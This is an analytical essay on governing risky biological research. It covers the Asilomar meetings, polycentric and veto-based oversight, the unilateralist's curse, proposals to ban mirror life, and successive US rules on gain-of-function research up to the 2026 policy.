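It is harder to show that a broader meeting would have prevented the later conflict, since GM crops reached farmers about twenty years afterwards. Leaving out biological weapons looks worse in hindsight. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme at the time. They were very unlikely to disclose it at the meeting in California, but discussing deliberate misuse might have led to earlier safeguards.

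The narrow agenda also let the participants agree within days on rules that NIH could use. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) defends the meeting for setting norms and giving scientists a way to reconsider risks. Scientists later loosened the rules when the original fears proved greatly overstated. But they learned only about the risk of accidents, because that was all they had asked about.

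### One statement or twenty-seven

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for a summit called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. According to Cobb, who took part, the group was deliberately varied. A fifth were younger researchers, and there were also social scientists, artists, Indigenous people, and both critics and supporters of GM crops. They discussed pathogens and biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the public's role in biotechnology.

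The participants drafted nearly 30 documents because a single statement for the whole meeting was out of the question and even one for each theme soon proved infeasible. They called the documents entreaties, or earnest requests for consideration, and spent three months revising them. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, an entreaty needed the endorsement of at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people, to pass, and 27 did.

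The entreaties vary greatly. One condemns biological weapons. The most detailed, on AI, proposes graded access to biological AI models, among other measures. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) presents a video that participants in the Indigenous Biotechnologies track made together. Two more, on genetic engineering in conservation, set out the arguments on each side without choosing one, which is close to what Stirling recommends.

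This format gave minorities a way to put their views on record, and people could endorse an entreaty without accepting every word. But an entreaty could pass even if 90% of the participants had not endorsed it, and two entreaties with contradictory advice could both pass. A reader cannot tell whether participants who did not endorse an entreaty disagreed with it or had not read it.

A further loss, according to *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a Making Science Public blog post, is that regulators no longer have a promise from scientists to turn into policy. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, and NIH turned it into official guidelines. In the entreaties, the signatories ask other people to act but commit themselves to nothing, so nobody is accountable if nothing happens.

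That is true of the signatories but too pessimistic about regulators. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the research, and an agency could adopt a good proposal from an entreaty even if its writers had promised nothing. But the agency would lack evidence that most of the field would accept the rule. Broad support for a statement provides some evidence of this, though 30 endorsements provide very little.

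Inviting a varied group did not guarantee that the hardest subjects would be discussed. Cobb reports that the participants did not debate gain-of-function research, although the organisers had specifically highlighted it. They also left out gene drives, although some critics of the technology attended.

Other critics objected to how the organisers chose the guests. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement in which 49 organisations, including GMWatch, rejected the summit as "a closed-door event of screened participants". According to the article, several scientists critical of biotechnology applied to attend but did not get in. The signatories wanted governments to regulate biotechnology through financially independent bodies with clear duties. A supporter of the summit, writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, also recalled being "among the few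 Africans" who took part.

### Many centres of authority

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied places where many authorities governed side by side. Reformers in the 1970s thought the numerous police departments in American cities were inefficient and wanted to merge them. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large centralised department did better than smaller ones across several measures. But cities did better with only a few providers of specialised services such as radio communications and crime laboratories.

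The definition of polycentric governance dates from 1961, when Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They left open whether the centres would work together as a system. Michael McGinnis has proposed a more formal definition, which also doesn't require an orderly outcome because nobody can presume there will be one.

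By analogy, a university committee that knows its own laboratories might supervise everyday work better than a distant ministry, while a few specialist centres could test AI models for everyone. But the analogy fails for harm, because a bad police department mainly hurts its own town, whereas an outbreak could spread far beyond the jurisdiction of whoever approved the experiment. Ostrom also saw an advantage in letting dissatisfied residents move to a better-run city, but a laboratory can likewise move to avoid strict supervision.

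### Permits and vetoes

Suppose ten laboratories independently discover the same method of altering a virus, and each decides for itself whether to publish. All want to do good, but publication would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. In general, if each of n independent actors wrongly proceeds with probability p, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

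Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that when well-meaning actors each follow their own judgement, somebody will take such an initiative more often than is best. The choice effectively falls to whoever most underestimates the harm. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much. More careful judgement helps, but to bring the group's risk back down to 5%, each of the ten laboratories would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.5%.

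Something similar happened with Evo 2, a genome model. Its developers left the sequences of known human viruses out of the training data. Rice University reports that within a month a user had reintroduced such data and put the resulting model online. Whether or not that model was dangerous, a single user who disagreed with the developers' precaution was able to undo it.

Schubert (2022) lists three remedies for the unilateralist's curse: deciding as a group, discussing the matter before acting, and deferring to what the others believe or do. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity is a form of deference. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support the principle. Lone dissenters have sometimes been right, as they were about the ozone layer.

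Those dissenters were warning people, though, and a scientist can argue against a consensus without doing anything irreversible. The case for conformity is therefore strongest for irreversible acts, such as posting a dangerous method or model online, and it doesn't justify keeping quiet about a danger.

Adding overseers reduces the risk when all of them have to approve a project. Suppose a funder, a university committee and a DNA supplier each check a dangerous project, and each would miss 20% of such projects. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The proposals collected in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* include a "web of prevention", in which local controls still work if national oversight fails.

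The three checks may not fail independently. If all three use the same outdated list, they will miss the same things, and the chance that they all miss the project could be as high as 20%. The calculation also assumes that the project has to pass all three checks, but a theoretical project that needs no DNA would never reach the supplier.

Vetoes also block safe work. The following table assumes that each of three reviewers rejects 10% of safe projects and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

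| Approvals needed | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Safe projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

If the reviewers always made the same mistakes, every row would show 20% and 10%. Differences in judgement therefore make a veto system safer, because one reviewer may notice what the others miss. In a permit system, where a single approval is enough, those differences make it more likely that someone will be too optimistic.

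So whether more overseers make research safer depends on what power each of them has. Requiring every overseer's consent might be acceptable for the few experiments that could start a pandemic, even if it blocks a quarter of the safe ones, but it would be absurd to block that many for routine work on enzymes.

### Everyone's job

Overseers may also become less careful because they know others are checking. If each of the three reviewers relied on the other two and missed 60% of dangerous projects instead of 20%, about 22% would get past all three, slightly more than the 20% that one conscientious reviewer would miss. The public would also find it harder to know whom to blame, since each reviewer could point to the other two's approval.

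A government can reduce this problem by putting one named body in charge of the final decision. It can also require reviewers to record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, and send them test cases with known answers to find out who has stopped checking. These measures would make the system more centralised without abolishing the local committees or removing vetoes.

### Choosing the laxest overseer

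When several authorities can each grant permission, an applicant can look for the most lenient one. If one country refuses a company permission for a risky experiment, the company may apply in another, and countries differ greatly in their capacity to check what it does. A common minimum standard would help, as would a duty to disclose earlier refusals. Authorities could still add stricter rules.

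Companies don't always flee regulation. After Asilomar, local governments in the Boston area developed their own rules for recombinant DNA. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that these events made commercial biotechnology possible there instead of hindering it, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Boston's universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, so the rules don't fully explain the industry's growth, but evidently they did not drive it out. But a company planning an experiment that no responsible regulator would approve has a much stronger reason to leave.

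### Disagreements that may not end

Pluralism can be slow. If officials wait until everyone agrees, a dangerous model may be online before they act. *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology* argues that agreement on how to govern the field may never come, because the technology itself keeps the dispute going.

The argument has three parts. Danger depends on people and their circumstances as well as on tools, as Evans also pointed out, so nobody can establish who has a dangerous capability the way inspectors can count warheads. Biology matters to doctors, farmers, soldiers and many others, who want different things from its rules. The possible benefits are as large as the possible harms, so both sides have good reason to keep disputing the rules. Better tests of AI models would not end the dispute, because a test that revealed a dangerous capability might also reveal a valuable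 one.

This explains a lot, including why more evidence about uplift has not led to agreement on how to respond. But "essentially" is probably too strong. Scientists did come to agree that they had exaggerated the dangers of most recombinant DNA work. The post itself cites successful cooperation among similar organisations, such as DNA suppliers, and on narrow subjects, such as export controls. It also recommends measures that do not need wide agreement, including DNA screening, cleaner indoor air and better treatments.

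Officials can also act while the argument continues. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee, one of Stirling's examples, sets a single rate by vote and publishes its members' differing recommendations and reasons. A biosecurity board could do the same. If the harm would be irreversible, a temporary restriction could apply until the vote. The Bank has an easier task, though, because it can change the rate at its next meeting.

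### A seat without power

Consulting more people changes little if nobody has to act on what they say. When Congress threatened to legislate after Asilomar, scientists tried to satisfy their critics by adding a few public representatives to the NIH committee on recombinant DNA. Jasanoff and colleagues doubt that these members had much effect on policy. They also criticise citizens' juries and similar exercises, which usually happen once, follow an agenda written by experts, and fail to reach poor and marginalised people.

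They would involve the public earlier, when officials decide which questions to study, and would revisit those questions as experience accumulates. They borrow this approach from a 1996 report by the US National Research Council. For a biological AI model, residents and patients might first help decide whether officials should compare releasing it with a ban, with restricted access or only with doing nothing. Specialists would then study those options, and the same residents and patients would meet again to consider the results. The choice of options could usually be public, though some technical details would have to stay secret.

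Giving every group a veto would go further, but it would also block more safe projects. A group can have real influence without a veto if officials must answer its objections in writing and it is free to recommend against the technology altogether. In 2011 Germany's national Ethics Council considered whether doctors should be allowed to test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. Eleven members wanted to forbid the practice in all circumstances, and thirteen favoured allowing it under strict conditions. Parliament followed the majority, but the council's report also included the minority's case for a ban.

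## The case for fixed prohibitions

Eleven German council members wanted to forbid embryo testing in all circumstances, which would have left doctors and committees nothing to decide. Some scientists think governments should likewise prohibit certain work in the most dangerous areas of biology in advance, by a rule that is hard to change, instead of letting reviewers weigh each proposal and learn from the results.

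The argument has four premises:

- The work could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
- Its benefits are small, or people can get them in another way.
- The people who review proposals have an interest in approving them.
- Limits that reviewers apply case by case wear away over time.

If work could cause terrible harm and offers only small benefits, a competent review board would refuse every application to do it. The case for a government prohibiting the work in advance therefore depends on reviewers being biased and limits eroding.

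### Mirror life

The proposed ban on mirror life fits this argument best. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Living things mostly use one form. For example, the amino acids in natural proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some of the reversed versions. Mirror life, which does not exist today, would be an organism with only reversed molecules, most likely a bacterium.

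In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and Agashe, argued that nobody should create a mirror bacterium "unless compelling evidence emerges" that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had long hoped to build one, and most had at first doubted that it posed a major risk. They thought the capability was at least a decade away, and two of them estimated 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health.

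The immune system recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, but in experiments mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. They argue that a mirror bacterium might instead stay and multiply, in animals and plants as well as people.

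Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it. It would find less food than its natural counterpart, but some common bacteria can live on widespread nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

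Each step has some evidence behind it, but nobody has observed the whole sequence. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, writers from the National University of Singapore who favour limits accept that many of the risks are "scientific extrapolations, not settled science". Confirming some of them would require making the organism. Adamala and colleagues argued that a mirror bacterium might not need special equipment to infect a host if the host's defences never cleared it. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers have said that reversed molecules would also have an opposite effect, making it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

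The claim that nobody could reverse the harm has better support. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), few existing antibiotics would work. Scientists should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but making and distributing them quickly would be very hard, and protecting every other affected species would probably be impossible. The probability of a catastrophe is unknown, but it would be irreversible. Waiting would not reveal the probability, since even thirty years without a catastrophe are compatible with a high annual risk.

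### What a ban would give up

Mirror molecules are already useful in medicine. The body's enzymes break them down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them, so a drug made from them can last longer. The Straits Times article gives the example of etelcalcetide, which is made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids and is used to treat some dialysis patients. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid.

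Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on this research, so the benefit at stake is limited to using mirror bacteria to make such molecules. WHO judges that advances in chemical manufacturing could meet the need for medicines without these bacteria.

But the alternative may cost more. Left-handed glucose, which tastes sweet but which people cannot digest, was patented as a calorie-free sweetener decades ago but never reached the shops because it was too expensive to make. Mirror bacteria might have made it cheaply. A cheaper sweetener is not worth a small chance of ecological collapse, but the example shows that replacing a banned method can cost more than most people will pay. People also know little about a technology's eventual benefits early in its development. That is a reason to make a ban reversible, but only a weak reason to permit the work now.

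### Biased reviewers and lucky ones

Some of the scientists who most wanted to build mirror life called for a halt, which shows that scientists do not always protect their own projects.

In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former mirror-cell researcher at the University of Minnesota concludes that self-regulation worked, but that the field was lucky. The researcher had worked on one part of the chemistry and was "not equipped to consider the ecological or human health implications". Separate work on biosafety happened to bring the researcher into the early conversations about the danger.

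This was a failure of knowledge more than of motive, and a ban would not have prevented it because nobody had noticed the danger. The scientists were also giving up something at least ten years away, so they had less to lose than a researcher whose next grant depends on an experiment.

People who raise alarms also have interests. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel discussion in Geneva, says public agencies paid for early mirror biology, while the recent warnings have been associated with philanthropies linked to groups concerned with human extinction and the far future. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes a group that is drafting recommendations on how to prevent mirror life. Two of its four chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the *Science* article. These interests don't make the warning wrong, but a group tasked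 with prevention will probably not reconsider whether the danger is real.

Either kind of bias is a good reason to appoint independent reviewers. A government can do that without banning anything, so the case for fixed prohibitions also depends on the other premises.

### The growing agreement

Official bodies have mostly sided with the *Science* group on the organism itself. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert roundtable in January 2025, calls for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can reproduce. Many participants at a meeting held by NTI (2025), a US security organisation, wanted a global norm against creating mirror life. They discussed how research funders, suppliers and manuscript reviewers could help apply it.

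In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended a global forum to agree on "red lines" before it becomes feasible to create mirror organisms. The Straits Times reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium and that the United States prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms in July. No binding worldwide prohibition exists, and rules tied to public funding do not cover privately funded work.

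The endorsing bodies did not each investigate the biology from scratch, so their endorsements are weaker evidence than the same number of independent investigations would be. WHO, for example, relies heavily on the *Science* article and its technical report, which it calls the first in-depth assessment of the risks.

### Where the forbidden work begins

There is less agreement about the research that comes before a mirror cell. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) support the ban but consider it incomplete. (This is the sociologist John Evans, not Sam Weiss Evans, who called all research dual-use.) Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also signed the *Science* article. The five fear that some scientists will read the ban as permitting everything up to the last, nearly trivial step, and that others will read it as forbidding anything that might ever help make a mirror cell, which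 at the extreme would include biochemistry.

They also usefully explain why case-by-case limits erode. In human gene editing, some experts wanted to permit treatment only for "serious" disease. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but reviewers might then consider deafness, and later extreme shortness, with no obvious place to stop. By contrast, they say, the line between changing a patient's own cells and making changes that descendants inherit has held for about 50 years because anyone can grasp it.

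The line against heritable human gene editing has not held perfectly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Still, most scientists respected the line before and afterwards, so erosion seems to depend on how clear a limit is. A clear limit would help a review board as well as a legislature, so the risk of erosion supports precise rules more strongly than permanent ones.

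Evans and colleagues propose five places where a barrier might go. The first two involve the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

| Step to forbid | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Stops progress early | Blocks useful research on normal proteins and drugs |
| Building a mirror ribosome | A breach would be unmistakable | Blocks a possible way to make mirror drugs |
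| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Without an enclosure there is no cell | Very close to a finished cell, when investors may want to continue |
| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | The public already understands this boundary | Scientists have little reason to stop just short of it |
| Making a mirror cell that can live outside a laboratory | Permits the most research | Safeguards may fail, or someone may remove them |

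They do not settle on a forbidden step, but suggest that the mirror ribosome could be it for now. WHO notes that some scientists already treat the mirror ribosome as a red line. Adamala and colleagues would bar a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins, without singling out the ribosome.

A scientist at RAND, also writing in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objects that places to stop and think bind only people who follow rules. Governments can prepare for rule-breakers and limit the damage with other technologies, but a single violation might be too many with mirror life. People who want to cause a catastrophe cannot currently do the expensive basic research themselves. The scientist therefore wants legitimate laboratories to stop their own research far enough back to leave a "firebreak", even if that sacrifices some good science.

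This is the best argument for forbidding early steps, but it is hard to say how wide the gap between the forbidden step and a mirror cell must be. Research on ordinary, non-mirror biology is also narrowing that gap. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, a synthetic cell made from non-living components that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is neither mirror life nor fully alive, but as such methods improve, getting from a mirror ribosome to a mirror cell will take less work. A barrier that is far enough from a mirror cell in 2026 may therefore be too close by 2032.

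### Banning a capability before it exists

A ban on mirror life is a capability-based rule, even though such rules normally follow a test and there is no mirror organism to test. The ban names no species. It would cover a mirror copy of a harmless gut bacterium that is on no list of dangerous agents, because of what the copy might be able to do. The UN advisers apply the same criterion when they rate the risk of mirror molecules as low and the risk of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

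Unlike an AI company, which can test a finished model and decide not to release it, a laboratory could test a mirror bacterium only by making one, so the ban rules out such tests. Adamala and colleagues warn that once a version weakened for safety existed, someone could remove the safeguards fairly easily. A rule that waited for proof would take effect after the most dangerous step. RAND reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, according to kz24.news, and proposed that governments aim to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, because it might be too late to correct mistakes once the first organism existed.

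Mirror life is a clear application of the capability criterion, with an exception to the practice of testing first. The exception needs limits, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology. Critics of mirror life published a 299-page technical report and invited rebuttals. Governments could reasonably require a similarly detailed causal account, open to challenge, before they ban any other capability in advance.

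### Enhanced pathogens

Some critics want to prohibit experiments that laboratories can already do and that make natural pathogens more dangerous. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), whose weekly essays are published by the US campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the July 2026 US policy, which prohibits several kinds of this work and sends doubtful cases to an independent body. In his view, the research had gone ahead for 20 years with too little reflection, helped by decisions by the leaders of its main US funder.

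Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the best-known of these critics, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2022 that oversight should have the force of law and cover research regardless of who funds it. He wanted oversight assigned to an agency that neither funds nor performs research.

The premise that reviewers are biased is much stronger here than for mirror life, because the experiments are already under way, careers depend on them, and a funding agency that approves a project is also judging its own programme. Ebright's independent agency would address this bias directly, and it could still approve some experiments under binding rules.

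The premise that the benefits are small is weaker. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's definitions were broad, that its penalties were high, and that the ban would leave the country less prepared for infectious disease. Wain-Hobson quotes this statement to reject it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

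A hypothetical case shows why virologists worry about surveillance and vaccines. Suppose a monitoring team finds an unfamiliar mutation in bird flu from a dairy farm. To learn whether it helps the virus infect people, a laboratory might need to add the mutation to a strain that lacks it, which could make that strain more dangerous. Testing whether a virus could escape a new vaccine poses the same difficulty. Scientists can sometimes use weakened or partial viruses instead, but these may not behave like the real virus.

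Wain-Hobson calls the complaint that the prohibited categories are too broad "nonsense", because they largely match the Fink report's seven classes. This reply fails because the Fink committee proposed reviewing such experiments, not forbidding them. A broad category can do little harm if it only leads to a review, but it does more harm if it ends a project and puts a university's funding at risk. Wain-Hobson also asks why NIH would want to chill research that it pays for. NIH could do so unintentionally, because cautious administrators will avoid anything near a vague boundary when the penalty is severe.

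But the virologists' objection applies to broad bans. It does not show that every experiment is worth doing, and a government could still prohibit a few precisely described ones. Even Wain-Hobson praises case-by-case oversight for grey areas, arguing that no list can cover everything biologists will try.

### Ban, moratorium or presumption

People use "ban" for three different rules.

| Rule | When the work may go ahead | Main weakness |
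|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Only if lawmakers repeal it | A mistaken ban can last for decades |
| Moratorium with an exit condition | When stated evidence or safeguards appear | Someone must judge whether the condition is met |
| Presumption against approval | When an applicant proves that one project deserves an exception | Every application is another chance to approve something dangerous |

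The moratorium before Asilomar ended when scientists and NIH had written safety guidelines. A moratorium on human-animal chimera embryos ended in 2016. By contrast, most European countries prohibit heritable gene editing by law.

A presumption against approval is the most flexible of these rules, and it may be too flexible for work that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve each dangerous project with a probability of 2%. Over 50 independent applications for such projects, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A 2% error rate might be tolerable for work that could cause a local outbreak, but it is hard to justify for work on mirror life.

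The proposal by Adamala and colleagues, which newspapers often call a ban, is a moratorium because compelling evidence of safety would end it. They want governments to review the supporting measures regularly as science opens new routes. An adaptive framework can include such a rule if the rule has the parts that any planned revision needs. The question is fairly clear: would immune systems and natural predators control a mirror bacterium? Some data could come from studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, which does not require making the organism. But the *Science* article sets no date for a decision and does not specify who would judge whether the evidence was compelling. If studies of molecules could never provide compelling evidence, the moratorium would in effect be permanent.

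An adaptive framework can include a presumption even more easily, because reviewers can learn from earlier decisions and adjust the standard of proof. It cannot include a permanent ban, which no future evidence could change, but it can work alongside one. At the Geneva panel, Gérard Escher of GESDA argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks. A narrow ban on self-replicating mirror organisms would leave the rules for most of the field open to ordinary revision.

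The procedures for changing the two parts could differ. An expert board might move the barrier on precursor research further back by a simple majority, for instance after an advance like SpudCell, but would need published evidence and a larger majority to restore it. Lifting the prohibition on the organism itself could require a legislative vote.

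## United States rules on dangerous pathogen research

In less than ten years the US government went from reviewing the most dangerous pathogen experiments one by one to refusing to fund them. Over the same period it moved towards governing by capability, and mostly stopped using lists of organisms to decide which experiments needed attention.

### From one framework to two categories

In 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it worked out how to oversee them. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens".

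A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. It counted as enhanced if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent, so a virus collected from a wild bird did not count as enhanced, however dangerous it was. If NIH expected a project to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, a department-level panel had to review it before NIH could fund it. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

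The framework did not depend on a list of organisms, so it could cover a coronavirus, which the 2012 policy on dual-use research could not. But it applied only to projects that HHS funded, and the resulting pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Making a mild but contagious virus more contagious would not have led to a review.

The 2012 policy remained in force, and a companion policy from 2014 required universities to conduct their own reviews. In May 2024 the White House combined all these rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered nine experimental outcomes, such as drug resistance, for a list of agents much longer than the original 15. Category 2 covered work that might create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential, and it required a review by the federal department in addition to those by the university and the funding agency. According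 to COGR, an association of US research universities, NIH planned to require reports every year on Category 1 projects and every six months on Category 2 projects.

In *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, Gillum (2025) calls the 2024 policy a significant advance, partly because it came with 84 pages of guidance. Universities had a year to prepare. Some checked all their research against the new categories and rewrote their laboratory procedures, and some converted laboratories to higher containment.

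### Executive Order 14292

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order withdrew that policy, paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write a replacement. OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

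Two days after the order, in an *Implementation Update*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research. A further *Implementation Update* (2025) that June set out how NIH would terminate or suspend existing projects. The June definition covered work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page passed it on to the university's researchers. The order also required that the work could have significant consequences for society, but Gillum considered the order's definitions vague.

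Gillum also found that the order caused legal confusion because it did not explicitly repeal the 2014 policy or the 2017 framework. Universities could not tell whether the old rules had come back into force. According to Gillum, laboratories working on influenza, antibiotic resistance and vaccines were considering pausing or restructuring their programmes. The article came out less than three months after the order, so it is better evidence of confusion than of lasting damage to research.

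The article's survey evidence is about the older rules. Gillum had surveyed and interviewed biosafety officers and scientists, and reports that institutions differed significantly in how they interpreted federal requirements and in their capacity to follow them. Some imposed more restrictions than the hazard justified, while others missed credible hazards. The article gives no figures for these differences, but they are relevant to the dispute over lists because list-based rules evidently did not produce uniform decisions either.

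Gillum's alternative would sort research into low-, moderate- and high-risk tiers defined by experimental outcomes. Local biosafety committees would get clearer authority and federal funding, and assessments of risks and benefits would be public. A National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency, which Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024) had already proposed, would coordinate the system and draw on rotating panels of experts. Gillum does not specify the boundaries between tiers, and setting them is the hardest part of any such scheme.

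The proposal for a single agency has some outside support. The congressionally chartered National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology found that many of the agencies responsible for biosafety and biosecurity regard the work as peripheral to their main missions. *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* is a set of replies to a later essay by Gillum in Issues in Science and Technology. In one reply, however, a National Academies programme director points out that the government set up the NSABB in 2004 to be the type of body Gillum wants. But the NSABB only advises, so its record is little evidence of how an agency with legal powers would perform.

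Franz (2026), another respondent, worries that biosecurity rules will change with each administration instead of with the science. The order is a clear example because it cancelled the 2024 policy a day before the policy was due to take effect. Nobody could then learn whether it worked, which is what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning.

### Seven outcomes for any agent

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the administration released on 28 July, applies to research with any biological agent. Federal agencies may not fund such research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

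- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the government has dropped the list of organisms that went with them.

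| Rule | Organisms covered | What the work might do | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 named agents and toxins | Any of seven effects | Agency assesses the project and may require changes |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic once enhanced | Create, transfer or use the enhanced pathogen | Department reviews the project before funding |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | A longer list of agents and toxins | Any of nine outcomes | University and agency review the project |
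| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Pathogens with pandemic potential | Any of four outcomes | Department reviews it as well |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Any of seven outcomes, with serious consequences for society | No federal funding, with outside review of doubtful cases |

The policy defines a biological agent very broadly, as any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. This includes even bread mould, so the clause about societal consequences has to exclude nearly all the harmless research. The policy's examples of such consequences are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. A student who gives a harmless laboratory bacterium resistance to a common antibiotic, a routine step in genetics, may achieve one of the seven outcomes but is very unlikely to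 cause consequences like these, so the project would pass, though someone would still have to check it.

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first outcome.

### Where the ban begins

Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is a category between banned research and ordinary research. An agency may fund a project in this category only after an independent review body has examined it and recommended it as falling outside the ban.

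How a project is handled depends on how likely experts think an outcome is. If they think it technically possible but highly unlikely, the project needs no special review. If they expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", the project counts as potential and goes to the review body. If the risk is "substantial", the government will not fund the work. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either boundary, so an expert who saw a 10% chance that an experiment would widen a virus's host range could reasonably place the experiment on either side of the ban.

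In the earlier example of an unfamiliar bird-flu mutation from a dairy farm, scientists might need no review before adding the mutation to another strain if they had little reason to suspect that it helps the virus infect people. If they had some reason, they would need a review, and if they had strong reason, they would probably get no federal money. The experiment therefore becomes harder to fund as the question becomes more urgent. This is partly deliberate, because the evidence that makes the answer valuable also makes the experiment more dangerous. But the laboratory might have to rely on weakened or partial viruses when it most needs a dependable answer.

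The policy is also inconsistent in places. A footnote calls for weighing the benefits of research on medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but the opening section says prohibited research should not go ahead "in any circumstance". Potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research needs a risk mitigation plan before it can get funding, but the policy's definition of such a plan says it cannot be used to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this definition prevents a plan from ever permitting the research that requires one. The drafters probably meant that a plan should change an experiment until a prohibited outcome is no longer a serious possibility.

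ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, promises "a single, clear standard" in its summary of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But the American Society for Microbiology called the policy's distinction between prohibited and potential research "ambiguous as written". Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, quotes this complaint and disagrees with it, but the society is right on this point.

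### Duties, review and penalties

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project is prohibited or potential research and confirm the decision in writing. If it might be either, the researcher and a university committee (the institutional review entity) first analyze its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee must then write a full assessment and a mitigation plan. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated university official also certifies every application, under penalty of law.

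The funding agency then checks the researcher's answer and looks for dangerous projects that the university missed. It sends potential cases to a single review body for the whole government, which should reply within 90 days. Agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days when the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, but this does not lift the ban.

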